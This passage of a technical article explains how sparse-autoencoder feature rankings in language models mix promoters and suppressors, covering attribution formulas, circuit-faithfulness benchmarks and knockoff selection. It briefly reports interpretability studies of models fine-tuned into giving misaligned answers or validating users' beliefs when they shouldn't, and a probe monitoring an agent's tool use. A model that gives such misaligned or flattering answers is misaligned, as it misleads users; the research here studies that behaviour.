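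| C | +0.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| D | −0.8 | 0.4 | |
| E | +0.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| F | +0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Removing the top two features lowers the metric by only 0.3, although no other features have larger effects. Removing all six lowers it by 1.0, while removing only the four promoters lowers it by 3.0. A researcher who tested only the top four would see a drop of 0.4 and might conclude that the behaviour is elsewhere.

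A similar reversal occurred in a monitor for AI agents, which are language models that can call external tools such as a market-data service. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained a linear probe on SAE features of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B to estimate the probability that the agent's next step requires a tool. Setting the 5 top-ranked features to zero changed this probability by 0.236 on average. The change rose to 0.431 for the top 10, then fell to 0.384 for the top 20.

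The probe is linear, so each feature adds its activation times a fixed weight to the log-odds. Removing 20 features can therefore change the probability less than removing 10 only if the extra ten, taken together, oppose the top ten on at least one step. Tatsat and Shater tested only 10 steps, so the result is suggestive at most. They also reran only the probe, so the result applies to the monitor's estimate and not to the agent's decision to call a tool.

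### What the scores measure

Few studies begin by ablating every feature, because that takes a separate run of the model for each one. They use cheaper scores, and the sign of a score doesn't always say what removing the feature would do. In the table, $w$ is the weight vector of a linear probe trained to detect the behaviour:

| Score | How to compute it | What a positive value means |
|---|---|---|
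| Activation difference | Mean activation on texts with the behaviour minus mean activation on texts without it | The feature is more active when the behaviour occurs |
| Probe alignment | $w \cdot d_i$ | The feature raises the probe's output |
| Gradient | Mean of $d_i \cdot \nabla m(x)$ | Adding a little of the feature would raise the metric |
| Attribution | Mean of $f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot \nabla m(x))$ | Removing the feature should lower the metric |
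| Measured ablation | Mean of $m(x) - m(x')$ | Removing the feature did lower the metric |

Only measured ablation and, approximately, attribution give a feature a score whose sign matches that of its contribution. Activation differences and probe weights reflect association. Suppose features $f_1$ and $f_2$ always have the same activation, and the metric is $m = 2f_2 - f_1$. The metric then always equals their shared activation, so both features correlate perfectly with it. A researcher would take both for promoters, but ablating $f_1$ raises the metric.

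Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves activations in a direction in which they never vary across the observed texts, then for a broad class of possible models, no score computed only from observed activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of the intervention's first-order effect. The gradient provides this information.

In their experiments, the change implied by a probe had the same sign as the measured effect of an ablation in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for the gradient. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss, and the probe predicted zero for features active only at earlier tokens because it read only the last token. The low figure therefore doesn't show that probes usually get the sign wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, roughly a third of the tested feature–task pairs had a noticeable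 attribution but a probe prediction of almost zero.

An observational ranking can place a useful feature low. The "Turkish" suppressor, for example, ranked 23rd among the 39 features selected for the task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", although this removed a vector four times as long.

Guo and colleagues also used each method to select up to 10 features per task, then ablated each set on new prompts. Ablating the sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than ablating those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights in every combination of model and task. But they compared the absolute size of the average change, so a set whose ablation raises the output counts as much as one whose ablation lowers it. The result shows that attribution finds influential features, but not that they promote the behaviour.

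### Where the attribution formula comes from

The formula follows from removing a feature gradually. Let t be the fraction removed, so that the activation vector is

$$x_t = x - t\,f_i(x)\,d_i$$

At t = 0 the feature is intact, and at t = 1 it is gone. By the chain rule, the metric changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,m(x_t) = -f_i(x)\,\bigl(d_i \cdot \nabla m(x_t)\bigr)$$

Integrating from 0 to 1 and reversing the sign gives the exact contribution:

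$$C_i = m(x_0) - m(x_1) = f_i(x)\int_0^1 d_i \cdot \nabla m(x_t)\,dt$$

If the gradient hardly changes along the way, its value at the start can replace the integral. This gives the first-order approximation from the first section:

$$C_i \approx f_i(x)\,\bigl(d_i \cdot \nabla m(x)\bigr)$$

If the researcher ablates the feature at several tokens, the formula sums this term over those tokens. One backward pass gives the gradient for all features, so a researcher can estimate thousands of ablations with little more compute than one ablation takes.

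The approximation fails when removing the feature changes the gradient a lot. Suppose the metric is a probability with log-odds of 6, and the feature adds 8 to the log-odds. The probability curve is almost flat at 6, so the formula predicts a drop of 0.02. Removing the feature actually lowers the log-odds to −2 and the probability by 0.88. Marks and colleagues reduce such errors with integrated gradients, which average the gradient at 10 points between the feature's original value and its removal. In their models, the single-gradient version underestimated effects mainly in the earliest layers.

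Under mean ablation, the formula for a feature's contribution uses $f_i(x) - \bar f_i$ instead of $f_i(x)$, which can change the contribution's sign. If a feature has activation 0.2, its average is 1.0 and $d_i \cdot \nabla m(x)$ is +2, its contribution is +0.4 under zero ablation but −1.6 under mean ablation. The feature looks like a suppressor in the second case because mean ablation raises its activation from 0.2 to 1.0.

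Attribution also differs from the gradient alone because it is zero on prompts where the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature has activation 4 on a tenth of prompts, where the slope $d_i \cdot \nabla m(x)$ is +1, and is inactive on the rest, where the slope is −0.5. The average slope is −0.35, which suggests a suppressor, but the average attribution is +0.4 because the feature is active only where the slope is positive. Guo and colleagues trace this difference to the covariance between activation and slope, which can outweigh the product of their averages when a feature is rarely active.

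### Averaging before or after taking the absolute value

A ranking also needs a single number per feature, and the usual ways of getting one treat sign-mixed features very differently. Suppose a feature contributes +2 in half the contexts and −2 in the rest:

| Feature | Mean contribution | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 in half the contexts, −2 in the rest | 0 | 0 | 2 |
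| +0.5 in every context | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 in every context | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sign-mixed feature has the largest effect on every output, but removing it doesn't change the average. It therefore ranks first by the mean of its absolute effects and last by the absolute value of its mean effect. Neither measure distinguishes the steady promoter from the steady suppressor, so ranking by either can produce a set that contains both.

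It helps to report the signed mean together with the ratio

$$\frac{\lvert \text{mean of } C_i \rvert}{\text{mean of } \lvert C_i \rvert}$$

This ratio is 1 if the contribution never changes sign and 0 if the positive and negative contributions cancel exactly. A feature that contributes +2 in three quarters of contexts and −2 in the rest has a ratio of 0.5.

Marks and colleagues average each feature's effects, then keep the features whose mean exceeds a threshold in either direction. Their circuits can therefore include features that consistently promote or suppress the behaviour, but would leave out a feature whose positive and negative effects cancel. *Decodability is Not Causality* averages the absolute values of gradients, so its ranking keeps features whose effects change sign but discards all information about sign.

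### Probe rankings against gradient rankings

*Decodability is Not Causality* ranks the same SAE features in two ways, using a chat version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly. The first ranking is by how closely a feature's decoder direction aligns with a probe for truth, and the second is by the average size of the gradient of the "True" logit minus the "False" logit. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would have produced just two or three.

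They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| How they chose the features | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe alignment combined with activation | 17.6 |
| High on both the probe and the gradient ranking | 12.1 |
| Probe alignment alone | 6.1 |
| Gradient alone | 5.4 |
| At random | 0.8 |

The gradient ranking did no better than the probe ranking. This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, but they used attribution, which multiplies the gradient by the activation and keeps the sign. The gradient ranking here ignored both the activation and the sign, so it could favour features that are almost never active or that push in opposite directions. Most of the improvement came from adding information about activation.

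The random features matched the chosen ones only in number, and many were probably inactive, so 0.8% is easy to beat. The set chosen by probe alignment is a stricter comparison. Removing it took away 13.9% of the length of the residual stream vector, compared with 5.7% for the features high on both rankings, yet changed fewer answers.

The 16 features high on both rankings mostly pushed in one direction. On 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. As the list grew, the share of changed answers rose until about 96 features and then fell, while the model kept giving valid and confident answers. The paper attributes the fall to lower-ranked features that push the other way, as in the six-feature example. Ablating the promoters and suppressors separately would test this explanation.

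### OpenAI's selection by attribution

OpenAI researchers studying assistant features chose candidates by how much their activation changed during fine-tuning. This method can miss features that cause the behaviour but whose activation changes little. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) therefore compared it with selection by attribution in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*.

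They used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, and collected 35 pairs of responses, one misaligned and one aligned, to the same prompts. If L is the log-loss of a response, which is lower when the response is more likely, their score at each token is

$$\delta_i = -(\nabla L \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((x - \bar x)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation vector over many prompts. This is the mean-ablation formula applied to the component of x along $d_i$, not to the feature's own activation. Features with similar decoder directions can therefore get credit for one another's activity. Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtracted each feature's average score on the aligned responses from its average on the misaligned ones, and kept the 100 features with the largest difference.

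To check the list, the researchers subtracted each feature's direction from the misaligned model and added it to a separate, well-behaved one. Features chosen by attribution changed the rate of misaligned answers more often than features chosen by activation, and by more on average. The researchers found the same in a model that sometimes validates a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs of responses. One feature, active on emotionally charged political argument, ranked first in both cases. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

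This ranking keeps the sign, so the top of the list contains features that favour the misaligned response over the aligned one. Features that might suppress misalignment would be at the bottom, so a top-100 list omits them. A feature can also reach the top because it makes the aligned response less likely. The steering results show that many of the selected features can change the behaviour, but they don't measure the effect of ablating one.

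### Circuits that help and circuits that match the model

A circuit is a set of components that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Marks and colleagues test their circuits by keeping the chosen components and mean-ablating everything else. Let m(S) be the average metric when only the components in S remain, M the whole model, and ∅ the empty set. The faithfulness of S is

$$F(S) = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

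The score is 0 if the circuit recovers none of the model's performance and 1 if it performs exactly as well as the whole model. On new sentence pairs that test subject-verb agreement, about 100 components accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. When the circuits used neurons instead of features, recovering half the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B.

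Some of these components are reconstruction errors rather than features, and performance dropped sharply when Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream. They also exempted the first third of each circuit from the test, because components there respond to specific words that the new sentences don't contain. So the claim that the behaviour sits in 100 features would be too strong.

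Faithfulness is also a net measure. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5 might contain only weak promoters, or strong promoters together with strong suppressors. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, argue that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes: finding components that help, and finding components that matter in either direction. They give each purpose its own measure. If F(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a proportion k of the model's connections, then

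$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - F(k)\rvert\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when a method finds components that help. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is lower when circuits behave more like the whole model. The benchmark ranks connections by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

The six features from the first example show how the measures differ. The table gives faithfulness when a researcher keeps only the top features of each ranking:

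| Features kept | Ranked by signed contribution | Ranked by absolute contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average faithfulness | 2.15 | 0.87 |
| Average distance from 1 | 1.15 | 0.37 |

The signed ranking is better at finding features that help, and the absolute ranking comes closer to reproducing the model. A value above 1 means the circuit outperforms the whole model, because the circuit leaves out suppressors.

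Real circuits also outperform the whole model. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) report that the benchmark's standard selection method gives CPR values of about 2.5 for GPT-2 Small and 5.6 for Gemma-2-2B on the Mary and John task, so the circuits' average score is several times that of the full model. The full models would score lower if many of their connections worked against the right answer, although interactions between components could also contribute to the gap.

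*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method which correctly identifies strong negative components (suppressors) will include them early, which lowers faithfulness and worsens the CMD. In the six-feature example, adding B, the second most influential feature, increases the circuit's distance from the model from 0.5 to 0.7. The objection is fair if the aim is to find every influential component. But CMD measures how well a circuit reproduces the model, and a circuit that includes B without C reproduces it poorly. A benchmark for finding suppressors would have to score promoters and suppressors separately.

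### A procedure that keeps the signs

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by keeping promoters and suppressors apart throughout:

1. Before computing any scores, choose the metric, the replacement value and the tokens to edit, and set aside some prompts for testing.
2. On the remaining prompts, shortlist features by the average absolute value of their attribution, so that features with mixed signs stay in. Then ablate each shortlisted feature and record its contribution on every prompt.
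3. Make separate lists of promoters, suppressors and features with mixed signs.
4. Check on the test prompts that each feature keeps its sign.
5. Ablate the promoters together, then the suppressors together, then both lists. Repeat this for several list lengths and with matched random controls.
6. Keep only the promoters and ablate everything else, then add the suppressors back.

Signs can vary from sample to sample, so it matters to check them on new data. Nikankin and colleagues scored connections on 10 samples of the same task and found both positive and negative scores for 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5. Each score is an average over a whole sample, so reversals between individual prompts could be more common.

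To filter out unstable connections, they resampled the training data 10 times and computed an interval for each connection's score:

$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{10}}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across the resamples. They kept a connection if this interval lay entirely on one side of a threshold. The interval is too narrow as a measure of uncertainty about the data, because σ across resamples already estimates the standard error. Dividing it by √10 makes the filter more lenient, and more resamples would make it more lenient still without adding any data.

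On the validation data, the filter improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task but worsened CMD in four of them. For Qwen-2.5 on the Mary and John task, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. A researcher who wants to explain the model's actual behaviour should therefore report unstable features separately instead of discarding them.

Matched controls should be active on the same prompts and change the activation vector by a similar amount when removed. Even a ranking by measured ablation needs such controls. When Delisle and Tan left out the 2.3% of GPT-2's features most aligned with its massive activations, the average effect of the top 50 features on the loss fell from 0.097 to 0.013. In Gemma-2-9B it fell only from 0.018 to 0.015. Features with such large effects on the loss may rank highly for almost any behaviour, so a researcher should also ablate the top-ranked features on unrelated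 tasks.

Joint ablation is necessary because features' individual contributions may not predict the effect of ablating the whole list. Suppose either of two features can keep the metric at its normal level, but ablating both lowers it by 2. Each has an individual contribution of zero, so a ranking by single ablations would include neither. In the MIB benchmark, ablating connections one at a time on the Mary and John task in Qwen-2.5 gave a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.01 for the best gradient-based ranking of connections. Mueller and colleagues note that they used fewer examples for the one-at-a-time ablations, but also that separate effects may predict joint effects poorly.

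When a list spans several layers, removing one feature may also deactivate others on the list or activate features missing from it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studies five public pairs of TopK SAEs at different layers. In 74–89% of cases, zeroing one feature in the earlier SAE changed which features the later SAE selected. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in activations.

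The last two steps test necessity and sufficiency. If removing the promoters weakens the behaviour, the behaviour depends on them, at least under that intervention. If the behaviour survives when everything except the promoters is ablated, they are sufficient for it. But promoters alone may overshoot. In the six-feature example, they reach 3.0 times the model's normal performance, and the circuit returns to normal only when the suppressors are restored.

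### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

Searching thousands of features will turn up some that look relevant by chance. Knockoffs are a statistical method for limiting the expected share of such features in a selected list. Enkhbayar (2025) applied them to SAE features in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, using 4,096 movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in the SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M.

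The method creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each feature. Together, the knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real features, but they contain no further information about the labels once the real features are known. A classifier then has to predict the labels from the real features and the knockoffs. If $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the weights it gives feature j and its knockoff, the score of the feature is

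$$W_j = \lvert\beta_j\rvert - \lvert\tilde\beta_j\rvert$$

A feature that adds no information about the labels is as likely to get a positive score as a negative one of the same size. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features that score t or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number that score −t or lower. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below q, the method uses the smallest threshold t for which

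$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

and selects the features with $W_j \ge t$. With q = 0.1, Enkhbayar selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. For the condition to hold with 129 selections, at most 11 features can have had scores of −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The second part doesn't follow, because the test can miss weak or redundant features. Half of the irrelevant features should score below zero anyway, so a strongly negative score is not evidence that a feature is misleading, although Enkhbayar suggests it is. The guarantee requires knockoffs with the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which fits SAE activations poorly because most of them are exactly zero.

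The larger limitation for localisation claims is that knockoffs test association, so a selected feature need not be causally important, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. The score also uses the absolute values of the weights, which discards the direction of the association. Knockoffs can reduce the number of candidates before ablation, but they can't separate features that promote the behaviour from features that suppress it.

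The ablation results need their own correction for multiple testing. A researcher can test on new prompts whether each feature's mean contribution differs from zero, then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Guo and colleagues use to select features. The procedure sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at most $qr/n$, where q is the target false discovery rate, and selects the features with the r smallest p-values. Prompts written from the same template are not independent, so the test should treat them as a group.

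### Which localisation claims survive

Mixed signs don't undermine a claim about the net effect of removing a set of features. For example, the joint ablations by Hoang and colleagues show that the removed sets matter for their tasks, and this would still be true if some of the features were suppressors.

Showing that every feature on the list supports the behaviour requires more evidence. A researcher needs the signed contribution of each feature on new prompts, because a few strong promoters can outweigh several suppressors and still produce a large joint effect. The order of the list also needs separate evidence, because the feature with the largest activation difference may have almost no effect on the behaviour, and the one with the largest absolute effect may suppress it.

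Mixed signs are a particular problem for claims that a set of features does not matter to a behaviour. If ablating the whole set changes little, the features may have no effect, their effects may cancel, or other components may compensate. Ablating the features that promote the behaviour separately from those that suppress it can reveal cancellation. Detecting compensation requires ablating the compensating components as well.

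The strongest claim is that the behaviour is located in the listed features and nowhere else. This requires the list to be necessary and sufficient, with no backup outside it, and even then the result applies only to one SAE and one set of prompts. None of the circuits described here meets that standard. In a separate part of the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues also found that SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons for isolating a specific variable in a model's computation, such as the carried digit in an addition. The feature labels also need their own evidence, particularly for the most active features, which tend to be slightly less monosemantic.

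A localisation claim about a sign-mixed feature has to include the contexts it applies to. If a feature supports a behaviour in half of the contexts (+2) and opposes it in the rest (−2), a single rank cannot describe its role.
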